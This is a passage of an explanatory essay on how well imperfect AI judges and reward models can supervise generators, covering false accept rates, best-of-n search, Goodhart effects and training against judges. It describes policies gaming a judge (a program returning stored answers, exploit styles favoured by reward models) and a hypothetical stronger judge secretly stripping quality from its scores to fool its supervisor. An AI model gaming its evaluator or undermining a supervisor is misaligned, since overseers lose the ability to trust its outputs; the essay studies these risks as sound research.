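When good outputs are rare, the supervisor may need a false accept rate below 1 in 1,000, and showing that a judge is this reliable takes a large test. A judge with false accept rate f gets through n bad outputs without a mistake with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, she needs enough bad outputs that a judge with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect record:

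0.999ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

She therefore needs the judge to reject about 3,000 bad outputs without accepting any. If it accepts one, she needs about 4,700 in total. Rejecting all of 100 bad outputs would rule out only false accept rates above about 3%. With a false accept rate of 3%, a true accept rate of 90% and one good output in a hundred, more than three-quarters of the accepted outputs would be bad.

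At ten minutes each, labelling 3,000 outputs takes 500 hours. The evaluator can avoid most of this work when looking for false accepts, because they occur only among the outputs the judge accepts. If one output in a hundred is good, a batch of 3,030 contains about 30 good ones, and a nearly perfect judge will accept about 27 outputs. The evaluator can check those carefully and label only a sample of the rest to confirm that nearly all of them are bad. But this gives her little information about the true accept rate, which is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts. Even if she found all 30 good outputs and the judge had accepted 27 of them, that result would be compatible with any rate from about 73% to 98%.

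The calculation also assumes that the test outputs are drawn independently from the outputs the judge will see in use. If they are 100 bad programs in 30 slightly different versions each, the test may tell the supervisor little more than a test on 100 independent outputs would. If the developer replaces the generator, the supervisor may need a new test, because the judge's rates could change as much as they did between Llama and Qwen.

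All of this assumes that trusted labels are available. Burns and colleagues had them because they used tasks that people can already do, and they point out that nobody will have ground truth for tasks that only superhuman models can solve. A supervisor without ground truth has to find labels indirectly, and each method changes what she is testing.

She could test the judge on easier outputs that experts can check and assume the results carry over to harder ones. Burns and colleagues studied a related question by training models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well across the full range of difficulty, so the assumption may hold for some tasks. But someone would have to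 check it for each kind of task, and nobody can check it for the hardest outputs.

She could also insert flaws into good work, so that she knows in advance which outputs are bad. This can produce thousands of labels with little effort, but only for flaws that people think of inserting. A strong generator's mistakes may be much harder to spot, as Qwen3-32B's were. Or she could use questions whose answers she knows and the judge doesn't, such as the result of an unpublished experiment. These test the judge on real difficulties, but they are scarce, and many questions about plans and essays have no such answer.

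With any of these methods, she measures the judge on outputs that somebody can label, so she has to argue that it will do as well on the rest. A larger sample makes the measurement more precise but doesn't strengthen that argument.

### What to report for a judge

Fiedler recommends reporting both of a judge's rates with confidence intervals, along with the size and source of the labelled set, and making weaker claims when the rates are poor or vary between generators. The findings on difficulty and shared errors are reasons to add two more items. A report on a judge of computer programs might look like this (the numbers are invented):

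| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Both accept rates | Accepted 455 of 500 good programs (91%, interval 88% to 93%) and 3 of 3,000 bad ones (0.1%, interval 0.02% to 0.3%) |
| Source of the outputs and labels | Programs written by the model that the judge will oversee; two engineers labelled each one without seeing the verdict |
| Results by difficulty | True accept rate of 97% on the easiest third of tasks and 82% on the hardest |
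| Overlap with another judge | A second judge, with the same false accept rate, also accepted 2 of the 3 bad programs |

Readers can use these figures to estimate the judge's precision on their own generator's programs. If one program in a hundred is good, precision should be about 90%, or about 75% if the false accept rate is at the top of its interval. If their tasks are mostly hard, they should expect the judge to reject a larger share of good programs than it does on average.

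The last row covers only three programs, but it is strong evidence that the judges share a weakness. If their errors were independent, the second judge would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting each program, yet it accepted two. A supervisor who used both judges would have avoided only one of the three mistakes.

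## Searching for an output the judge accepts

Once a supervisor has measured a judge's accept rates, she can predict how well the judge will direct a search. Suppose she needs one good program and keeps asking the generator for programs until the judge accepts one or she reaches a limit of N draws. Each extra draw is another chance to get a good program, but it may also produce a bad one that the judge mistakes for good, which would end the search.

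### The ceiling on success

As in the case of the perfect judge, let p be the probability that a single output is good. The judge accepts good outputs at the rate t and bad ones at the rate f. On each draw, the probability that the output is good and the judge accepts it is

a = tp

and the probability that the judge accepts the output, good or bad, is

s = a + f(1 − p)

The supervisor needs a second draw with probability 1 − s, a third with probability (1 − s)², and so on. Adding up her chances of accepting a good output on each draw gives her probability of success:

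S_N = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(N−1) = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the probability that the judge accepts anything within N draws. The fraction a/s is the judge's precision.

Suppose that p is 0.1, t is 0.9 and f is 0.05. Then a is 0.09 and s is 0.135.

| Limit on draws | Accepts a good output | Accepts a bad output | Accepts nothing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 4.5% | 86.5% | 10.0% |
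| 10 | 51.0% | 25.5% | 23.5% | 65.1% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% | 99.5% |

Fifty draws almost always include a good output, but a third of the searches end with a bad one. The success rate cannot exceed 0.09/0.135, or 67%. On a harder task, where p is 0.01, the same judge limits the success rate to 15%, although coverage still approaches 100% with enough draws.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* pointed out this ceiling in 2024. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves the exact formula, which also holds if the user draws all N outputs first and picks one of the accepted ones at random. It also proves a bound that helps in deciding how far to search. False accepts reduce the chance of success by at most N × f, compared with an otherwise identical judge that makes none. If f is 1 in 1,000, the reduction over ten draws is therefore at most one percentage point. At 1,000 draws,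 N × f reaches 1, so the bound no longer limits the loss and the supervisor has to calculate the ceiling.

### When to stop looking

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* tested how much this matters for code using HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. It used the original tests as the judge and the much larger sets of tests from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the ground truth. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests, which contained no decimals, but failed the extended ones.

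The share of accepted programs that were wrong, averaged over many tasks, rose with the number of attempts. The generator solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so the searches still running after that are mostly on hard tasks, where precision is lower. On any single task, the generator doesn't get worse as the search goes on, and the formula gives the same precision for the first draw as for the fiftieth.

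The study illustrates this with a simple model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator gets 87% of attempts right on those and 13% on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. These figures determine how many searches end at each attempt.

| Attempt | Tasks on which the tests accept a good program | Tasks on which they accept a bad one |
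|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

If a bad program does as much harm as a good one does good, the user should give up after two attempts, because a third loses more than it gains. If a bad program does twice as much harm, she should stop after one. If it does ten times as much, she shouldn't use the model at all. These limits apply even if computing costs nothing, as the calculation assumes.

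Direct measurements on HumanEval gave similar results. When the penalty for a bad program was four times the reward for a good one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested. With a smaller penalty, the best limit was sometimes much higher, particularly for the Code Llama models, whose accepted programs got worse only slowly as the number of attempts rose. If errors carry no penalty, there is no reason to limit attempts. A user who cares about errors should trust a program less if it passed after twenty failures than if it passed the first time, even though the tests are the same.

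### Correct answers that nobody selects

The gap between coverage and success can be large. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* examines a public collection of 10,000 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. At least one answer is correct for 98% of the problems, but the model's most common answer is correct for only about 43%.

A majority vote finds the right answer only when the model gives that answer more often than any other. Suppose the model answers a problem correctly 5% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time. Among 10,000 answers, about 500 will be right, but the wrong answer will still win the vote. Taking more samples only makes the most common answer more certain to win.

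One remedy is to ask several judges, but they often make the same mistakes. The study also looked at another dataset, with 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, each judged by eight language models. For a third of these answers, at least six of the eight models accepted the answer. Asking more models and following the majority can therefore make the search worse.

The judge affects the ceiling a/s only through f/t, the acceptance rate of bad outputs divided by that of good ones. Using a majority vote of more judges lowers the ceiling if it raises this ratio. Suppose 40% of outputs are good, and every judge accepts the same 90% of them. Of the bad outputs, 60% each have a 75% chance of fooling a judge, and the other 40% each have a 5% chance. A single judge then accepts 47% of bad outputs, and the ceiling is 56%. The majority vote of a large panel accepts nearly all of the deceptive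 60% and almost none of the other bad outputs. It still accepts 90% of the good outputs, so the ceiling falls to 50%.

On the mathematics problems, replacing one verdict with the majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers. The rate for wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the condition holds, but success barely changed (between −0.3 and +0.1 points). The judges' mistakes overlapped less on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. There, using the majority of nine cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 points when the search could draw 64 answers.

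Adding a second generator has a similar limitation. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had failed independently on the MATH problems, splitting the samples between them would have gained about 5 points. The actual gain was 1.6 points, because the two models mostly failed on the same problems.

### Stronger generators and the same judge

Wrong outputs from stronger generators are more likely to pass. Zhou and colleagues found this with language-model judges, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports the same for fixed sets of tests. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, and the pattern held almost without exception across 17 models. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* found that weaker models' accepted programs are more often wrong. The two papers seem to conflict because both report a "false positive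 rate", but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measures the share of wrong programs that are accepted, while *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* measures the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

Suppose a weak model and a strong model each write 1,000 programs, and the tests accept every correct one. The weak model gets 100 right, and 1.5% of its 900 wrong programs pass, which is about 14. The strong model gets 900 right, and 31% of its 100 wrong programs pass, which is 31. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are therefore wrong (14 out of 114), compared with about 3% of the strong model's (31 out of 931).

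The example also shows why a weak model can't always catch up by trying more often. Its accepted programs are right at most 88% of the time, while the strong model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, without any tests. In the HumanEval+ experiment, several models had an accuracy ceiling below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. A better set of tests would raise the ceiling.

The problem may be easier to fix for judges that give scores. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used 19 reward models to judge wrong mathematics answers from two generators, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. With a fixed threshold, the larger generator's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller one's for 16 of the 19 judges. When each generator had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger generator's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19,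 which is what chance would produce. The reward models had apparently given the larger generator's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong. A supervisor can correct for that, but only with trusted labels for the new generator's outputs.

### The case for a strict filter

A search can still work with a judge that rejects many good outputs, because a low true accept rate mostly adds draws. A high false accept rate, however, lowers the ceiling. Suppose the supervisor in the first example, where a tenth of outputs are good, makes the judge stricter, so that t falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and f falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The ceiling rises from 67% to 91%, and the average search takes 20 draws instead of 7.

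This doesn't help someone who can make only one attempt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. An AI agent that submitted its only attempt fixed 32.5% of the issues. When it submitted the attempt only if a judge gave it a score of at least 0.5, it fixed 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes. With two attempts, a lenient threshold did better than none, and with four or more, a stricter one was best.

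Strict filtering worked well in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The goal was to prevent the new sentence from introducing an injury to any character, without making the stories worse. The researchers used people's labels to train a classifier that estimated the probability that a sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, they discarded the sentence and had the model write another.

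The researchers could set the threshold as low as about 0.2% with almost no loss of quality. People who compared filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones 49% of the time. The researchers then tested the classifier on 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The final version missed two of the injuries and rejected about a quarter of the harmless examples. Among the examples it accepted, about 1 in 37,000 contained an injury, compared with 1 in 41 before filtering.

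This is about the best result a defender of the argument from classifiers could hope for. A yes-or-no judge made free text about 900 times safer by one measure, without noticeably lowering its quality. But the conditions were favourable, because nearly 98% of the examples were harmless to begin with, so the filter could reject many of them and still leave plenty. Ziegler and colleagues say it is untested whether other open-ended tasks allow such strict thresholds. With only two misses, the true miss rate could also easily be three times as high.

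The figure of 1 in 37,000 also comes from labelling a fixed batch, and a search could do worse. The classifier rejected 50% to 60% of the sentences it saw during the search, roughly twice the rate in the random batch, probably because a search draws more samples from stories where an injury is hard to avoid. If 99% of the generator's continuations of a scene contain an injury, and the judge accepts half of the harmless sentences and 1 in 1,000 of those with an injury, then about one accepted sentence in six would contain an injury.

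A search can also satisfy the judge without giving the user what she wanted. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* shows some continuations of a scene in which a plane drops a nuclear bomb. The only one to pass the filter, at a threshold of 0.8%, was an author's note like those fan fiction writers add to their stories. The judge was right that nobody gets hurt in the note. Separate human ratings, not the classifier's scores, suggest that such evasions were rare enough not to affect average quality.

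The researchers also paid people to look for injuries that the classifier would miss, and retrained it on what they found. This adversarial training doubled the average time people needed to find another miss, from 13 to 26 minutes, using a tool that suggested which words to change. In one passage they found, which the classifier gave a 0.1% chance of containing an injury, a man sits in a fireplace while the flames lap at his flesh. A determined person can therefore find a miss in less than half an hour even when misses almost never turn up in random sampling.

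Retraining made no measurable difference on random examples, since the original classifier had also missed two injuries out of 2,447. In a later assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), the team at Redwood Research wrote that they had aimed for a system that never produced an injury, as far as they could tell. They fell well short because random samples still contained failures and adversarial training had not eliminated egregious ones. They didn't consider this proof that the approach can't work, because poor choices in training might explain the result.

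### Choosing the highest score

If the judge gives scores, the supervisor can use best-of-n instead of a threshold. She then always gets an output, and a larger n means a higher score. Whether it also means a better output depends on where the judge makes its mistakes.

Researchers describe how hard such a search pushes by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the generator. To calculate it, they ask how many times likelier the search has made each output, take the logarithm, and average over the outputs that the search returns. Many papers give the divergence of best-of-n as

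log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 1.8 for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is only an upper bound. It is close to the true value when the generator rarely produces the same output twice and no two outputs tie. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n is, the search can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69.

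The same reasoning applies to a judge that can only accept or reject. If it accepts a share s of outputs, a search can multiply the probability of each accepted output by at most 1/s, so the divergence stops growing at log(1/s). That limit is 2.0 for the judge in the first table, which has s = 0.135. If the judge gives a finely graded score instead, the divergence keeps growing with n.

Reddy M and Karmakar prove what happens in the simplest case, where scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of ρ. With both measured in standard deviations from the average, true quality splits into two parts:

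true quality = ρ × score + a remainder unrelated to the score

Choosing the output with the highest score raises the part of true quality that the score predicts and leaves the remainder at zero on average. The expected gain in true quality is therefore ρ times the expected highest score. The highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so with a judge whose correlation is 0.5, the expected gain is 0.88 standard deviations. With 1,000 draws, the highest score averages 3.24 and the gain is 1.62. This judge needs roughly 2,700 draws to match a perfect judge with 16.

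In this model, more searching always helps, but each extra draw adds less. Real judges don't follow the model closely. In one of the same paper's experiments, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of a perfect judge's result with 4,096 draws. Some language-model judges with a correlation of only 0.12 still achieved 74% with 32 draws. They predicted quality poorly overall but recognized the best outputs well, and best-of-n depends on the top of the ranking.

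Searching harder can also make the result worse. Reddy M and Karmakar had a judge choose among programs of up to a few arithmetic steps. The judge looked only at surface features, such as which steps appeared and in what order, and never ran a program. A program's true quality was the share of eight test inputs on which it gave the right output. A single random program scored 0.08. Selecting programs by running them raised quality to 0.83 with 2,048 draws. When the judge selected, quality peaked at around 512 draws and then fell to 0.10, even as the judge's scores kept rising. In a second experiment with a much larger range of programs, quality levelled off instead of falling.

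### Rare, large errors

A few outputs that the judge greatly overrates are enough to produce this kind of decline. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score equals true quality, except that one output in a thousand, chosen regardless of quality, has a flaw that adds 10 points to its score. A supervisor who accepts outputs above some minimum score gets these results:

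| Minimum score | Average true quality of accepted outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 |

Raising the minimum from 1 to 2 helps, but at a minimum of 4, only one output in about 32,000 passes on merit, while one in a thousand passes because of the flaw. Nearly everything the judge accepts is then no better than an output picked at random, even though she would make only about one mistake in a labelled test on a thousand typical outputs.

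Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of this. They treat the score as true quality plus an independent error and ask what happens as the minimum score rises without limit. If the errors are light-tailed enough, meaning that large ones become rare very quickly, average true quality also rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and high-quality outputs become rare much faster than large errors do, average true quality falls back to that of an unselected output. In the table's example, quality would recover once the minimum was too high for the flaw to reach, but heavy-tailed errors can be large enough to reach any minimum.

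Kwa and colleagues also checked two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests the errors are too and is mildly reassuring about the reward models of that time. But the favourable theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, which they think is probably false in practice. For example, a judge that overrates long answers makes larger errors on long answers than on short ones.

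A judge that works against its supervisor could do damage without giving any extreme scores. Suppose the supervisor's only trusted judge is weak, with scores that correlate 0.3 with true quality, and the supervisor uses it to check a stronger judge. Under the normal model, the stronger judge could copy the weak judge's scores but remove exactly the part that reflects quality. Its scores would still correlate 0.95 (√(1 − 0.3²)) with the weak judge's, but best-of-n selection with the stronger judge would not improve quality. The weak judge's scores would barely reveal the problem, averaging 1.68 for the stronger judge's choices from 16 outputs and 1.77 for the weak judge's own choices. This is an extreme case, but a student that had learned only its supervisor's prejudices would do the same harm without working against the supervisor.

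Whether it is better to accept any answer that scores above a threshold or to take the top-scoring answer depends on the judge. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compared the two methods on the same answers. In mathematics, the answer with the highest combined score from many judges was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that a language model had accepted. On GPQA, the top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single yes-or-no verdict. Measuring the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't show which method is better, because the top-score method depends only on how often the answers the judge scores highest are correct.

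### Building an output piece by piece

All these searches judge only finished outputs. If good outputs are very rare, this takes too long, and judging unfinished outputs could save a great deal of work.

For many problems, anyone who can decide whether a solution exists can also find one. Suppose a van has 30 deliveries to make, and a judge can say whether it is possible to make them all on time. A planner who knows nothing about routes can ask whether it is still possible if the van goes to the bakery first. If the judge says no, she tries another first stop. Once the judge says yes, she keeps that stop and moves on to the second. She needs at most 465 questions to find a route, although there are more than 10³² possible orders. Complexity theorists call problems self-reducible when fixing one choice leaves a smaller problem of the same kind.

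This is the strongest form of the claim that yes-or-no judgments are enough, because the generator needs no skill and the result depends entirely on the judge. But the planner is asking whether an unfinished route can still become good, and a judge trained on finished routes may be unable to predict that. For an essay or a plan, the question is also too easy to be useful, because a good enough writer could turn almost any opening paragraph into a good essay. The judge therefore has to estimate how likely this particular generator is to finish well.

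*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) calls that estimate a value function. With a perfect value function, a generator can choose each next piece in proportion to how likely it was to write that piece and how promising the result would be. It then produces good outputs in exactly the same proportions as if it had written whole outputs and thrown away the bad ones, but can do so exponentially faster. However, computing the true value is usually infeasible, so developers train a model to predict it from how sample continuations turn out, and the model makes mistakes.

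Even a judge that rarely errs is likely to make a mistake somewhere in a long output. If it errs on average once in 1,000 steps, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To have a 90% chance, it could err only about once in 10,000 steps. Some errors are harmless. If the judge wrongly rules out the bakery as a first stop, another stop may do just as well. But if it approves a first stop that makes the rest of the plan impossible, every later choice is wasted unless the planner can go back and change it.

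Rohatgi and colleagues describe two judges whose errors look minor. The first slightly overrates any text that ends in a particular letter. The generator therefore picks that letter a little too often at every step, and over a long text this shifts the outputs far from the right proportions, even if each output is acceptable. The second judge's ratings are always one step late, so they reflect how good a choice was only after the next one. This judge doesn't help a generator that only moves forward, because it rates every option for the next step equally.

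A judge that detects a mistake one step late is still useful if the search can undo that step. At each point, the VGB method either adds a piece of text or removes the last one, with odds that depend on the judge's estimates for the current text and for each possible extension. If every extension scores poorly compared with the current text, the search will probably go back a step.

They prove that errors then stop accumulating, provided that the judge's estimate for every beginning is within a fixed factor of the truth and that the search has a perfect test for finished outputs. The search can then produce good outputs in proportions arbitrarily close to the right ones. In the best version, the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the output's length, so an output of 1,000 pieces takes something like a million steps. This is slow, but far faster than generating whole outputs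 until one happens to be right. In experiments with trained judges, on tasks such as producing balanced brackets and writing test cases for Python programs, VGB matched the intended mix of outputs better than simpler methods did, but usually needed more computation.

If the judge of finished outputs is imperfect too, the guarantee is weaker, though errors still don't grow with length in the same way. Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient search can guarantee a useful result if the only assumption is that the judge's estimates are close to the truth on average over the text the generator normally writes. If one output in a million is good, a judge could be wrong about the later stages of every good output and still look almost perfect on a random batch of unfinished ones.

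## Training a model against the judge

Training against the judge makes the generator produce accepted outputs more often, whether the judge accepted them for good or bad reasons, whereas a search leaves the generator unchanged.

Suppose a developer has a long list of training methods, and one in ten produces a trustworthy model. She has a test that 90% of trustworthy models pass and 90% of untrustworthy ones fail. If she picks methods at random and trains 100 models, about 9 trustworthy and 9 untrustworthy ones will pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being trustworthy, up from 10% before the test.

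Suppose she uses the test during training, penalizing the model whenever it fails. An untrustworthy model that fails may need only a small change to pass, such as learning to recognize the test's questions, and training may well produce that change before it makes the model trustworthy. In the worst case, every model passes, and the chance that a passing model is trustworthy falls back to 10%.

The 50% figure assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that it is equally likely that one method in five works or that none does. On average, one in ten still works, and a developer who tries long enough will get a passing model either way. But that model has a 69% chance of being trustworthy in the first case and no chance in the second, or 35% overall. Filtering whole models is also expensive, because only 18% of them pass in the original example and the developer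 needs between five and six full training runs on average to get one that does.

Some researchers reply that training on a test can still be the better choice. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is good = odds that any model is good × (share of good models that pass / share of bad models that pass)

Filtering doesn't change the first factor, the odds that a model is trustworthy before the test. It relies on the second, which is how much passing the test raises those odds. Training on the test may ruin the second factor but improve the first. In the example, filtering gives odds of 1/9 × 9, or 1 to 1. If training on the test let every model pass but also made 60% of them trustworthy, the odds would be 1.5 to 1. That could happen if the test shaped a model early on, while it was still too weak to fool anyone. Defending premise 4 therefore requires evidence that training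 on a judge's verdicts improves outputs faster than it makes those verdicts less reliable.

### What a yes or a no teaches

With a yes-or-no judge, the reward is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If the judge accepts 2 answers out of 8, the average is 0.25, so the accepted answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the rejected ones have −0.25. The algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

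If the judge accepts all 8 programs or rejects all 8, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. When the judge accepts a share A of outputs, this happens with probability A⁸ + (1 − A)⁸. That is less than 1% if A is 0.5, but 92% if A is 0.01 or 0.99.

If a model produces an acceptable output with probability A, the variance of its 0-or-1 reward is A(1 − A), which is largest at A = 0.5 and zero at A = 0 and A = 1. The simplest policy has one adjustable number, θ, with A = σ(θ), where σ is the logistic function. The slope of A with respect to θ is also A(1 − A), so the same small change in θ raises A about 250 times as much at A = 0.5 as at A = 0.001. A very strict judge can still guide a search, which only takes longer, but it provides almost no signal for training.

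The policy also has to become better at producing accepted outputs that are good. Of the 100 versions of the orders program, the judge accepted 18 good ones and 8 bad ones. Suppose that the 8 bad ones are copies of one program that returns stored answers, while the other 92 programs are all different. The policy then has an 8% chance of producing that program and a 1% chance of producing each of the others.

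In a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible program, exact gradient training raises each accepted program's parameter in proportion to that program's current probability. The trick's parameter therefore rises eight times as fast as that of any good program at first, and its lead keeps growing.

| Share of outputs the judge accepts | Share of accepted outputs that are good |
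|---|---|
| 26% (before training) | 69% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 3% |

The judge hasn't changed and would still classify 90% of the original batch correctly. It accepts more than twice as many good programs as bad ones in that batch, but training still favors the trick because the policy's probability is concentrated on it and spread thinly across the good programs. Real models share parameters between outputs, so rewarding one good program makes similar ones more likely. That could preserve the good programs in this example, or it could spread the trick to other tasks.

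Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, equal to the KL divergence multiplied by a number β. The policy that maximizes the reward minus this penalty has a known form, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, use as a starting point:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

A yes-or-no judge gives every accepted output the same reward, so this formula multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. With β = 0.25, the judge would accept 95% of the new policy's outputs instead of 26%, and 69% of those would still be good. Ideal training with a penalty therefore works like a filter, which is probably the best theoretical argument for premise 4. But actual training may stop well before reaching the ideal policy, or use a penalty too weak to prevent the outcome in the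 table.

### A low error rate doesn't guarantee a good policy

A judge that gives scores can do much more damage. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study what a reward model's average error on its training data implies about a policy that maximizes its scores. They measure the harm as regret:

regret = (best achievable quality − quality achieved) / (best achievable quality − worst achievable quality)

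Their first result is that if every possible output has some chance of appearing in the data, a low enough average error keeps the policy's regret below any limit the developer chooses. But the error the theorem allows is proportional to the probability of the rarest output. Language models can write an enormous number of different texts, most of them extremely unlikely, so no developer could reach an error that low in practice.

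The second result is that for any fixed average error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. Suppose a working program is worth 1 point and a broken one 0. A reward model scores every program correctly except those with comments in Latin, which are all broken but get 2 points. If these make up one in 1,000 programs in the data, the average error is only 0.002, and a test on 500 programs drawn at random from the data has a 61% chance of including none of them. But a policy that maximizes the reward will write only broken programs with Latin comments, so its regret is 1, the worst possible.

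Gathering more varied data may not solve this. If there are more than 1,000 styles of bad answer, at least one makes up less than 0.1% of the data, however the developer chooses that data. In his summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model penalizes harmful answers. The reward model's training data may include few or no harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Giving that style a high score would barely affect the reward model's training error, but a policy could learn to write in that style.

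This problem would seldom arise in a search, because a generator that uses a style once in a million outputs will probably not produce it in a hundred draws, but training can make that style common.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that penalizing a model for drifting from its starting point doesn't remove the danger. Suppose the starting model nearly always writes good answers, all with the same score, and uses a bad style once in a million outputs. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.05, the ideal policy uses the bad style in half of its outputs when that style scores 0.69 points higher than the good answers, and in 99.8% when it scores one point higher. A yes-or-no judge can't cause this, since it never scores an accepted bad output above an accepted good one. A defender of verdicts could reasonably count that as an advantage over scores.

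These worst-case theorems show that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. A real reward model that has learned to penalize harmful answers in English will probably penalize many of them in other styles too. Lukas Fluri calls the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses. For the argument from classifiers, the theorems mean that low error on a fixed dataset can't establish premise 4 without further reason to think the remaining errors are harmless.

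### Accurate judges that teach badly

A judge can also fail in training without making any mistakes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy learns slowly from a reward model that gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the policy is likely to write, even if the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly. As the variance of the reward falls, the time the policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3.

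The same applies to verdicts. One judge might accept any working program, which is 20% of the policy's outputs, while another accepts only the best one in 10,000. Even if neither ever misapplies its own standard, the variance of the reward is 0.16 with the first judge and about 0.0001 with the second. The theorem's minimum training time is therefore about 12 times as long with the second judge, and the actual time could be much longer.

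Razin and colleagues trained a language model of 2.8 billion parameters against several judges, with another reward model as the ground truth. They built one judge by moving the true scores closer together, which left it perfectly accurate because the order didn't change. The language model improved more slowly with this judge than with several that correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's outputs. In the first few passes through the data, an inaccurate judge even worked better than the ground truth.

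Across the judges compared, the variance of the reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality after one pass, while accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28. The second correlation is negative partly because the comparison included a perfectly accurate judge designed to teach badly, so it isn't a reason to prefer inaccurate judges. When training continued long enough, policies trained with inaccurate judges stopped improving sooner, and some may get worse. Policies trained with accurate judges also reached the same true quality with less drift from the starting model.

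Best-of-n search doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always the best choice for this kind of search, as Razin and colleagues also prove.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They also used 113 reward models for best-of-16 search on seven tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. Accuracy on a classification test can therefore be a good guide to how well a judge will direct a modest search, which supports premise 3.

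A reward model's benchmark score was a much poorer guide to its performance in training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Low-scoring reward models tended to produce worse policies. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as a comparison model that scored 60.3 on the tests, provided the reward model suited the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they had started from a different version of the language model than the policy had. Training the reward model and the policy on mismatched prompts also made the results worse.

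These results may make training look safer than it is. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best policy from any point in training, across a range of settings. This is a fair way to measure how much a policy can improve by training against a judge, but it leaves out any later decline.

### What happens as training continues

To detect a decline in true quality, researchers need a measure that the policy isn't trained on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced a widely used substitute for human ratings. A large "gold" reward model labels which of two answers is better, and a second reward model, the proxy, learns from these labels. The policy trains on the proxy's scores, and researchers use the gold model to measure whether the policy's answers are really improving. The typical result is overoptimization, in which the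 proxy's scores keep rising after the gold model's scores start to fall.

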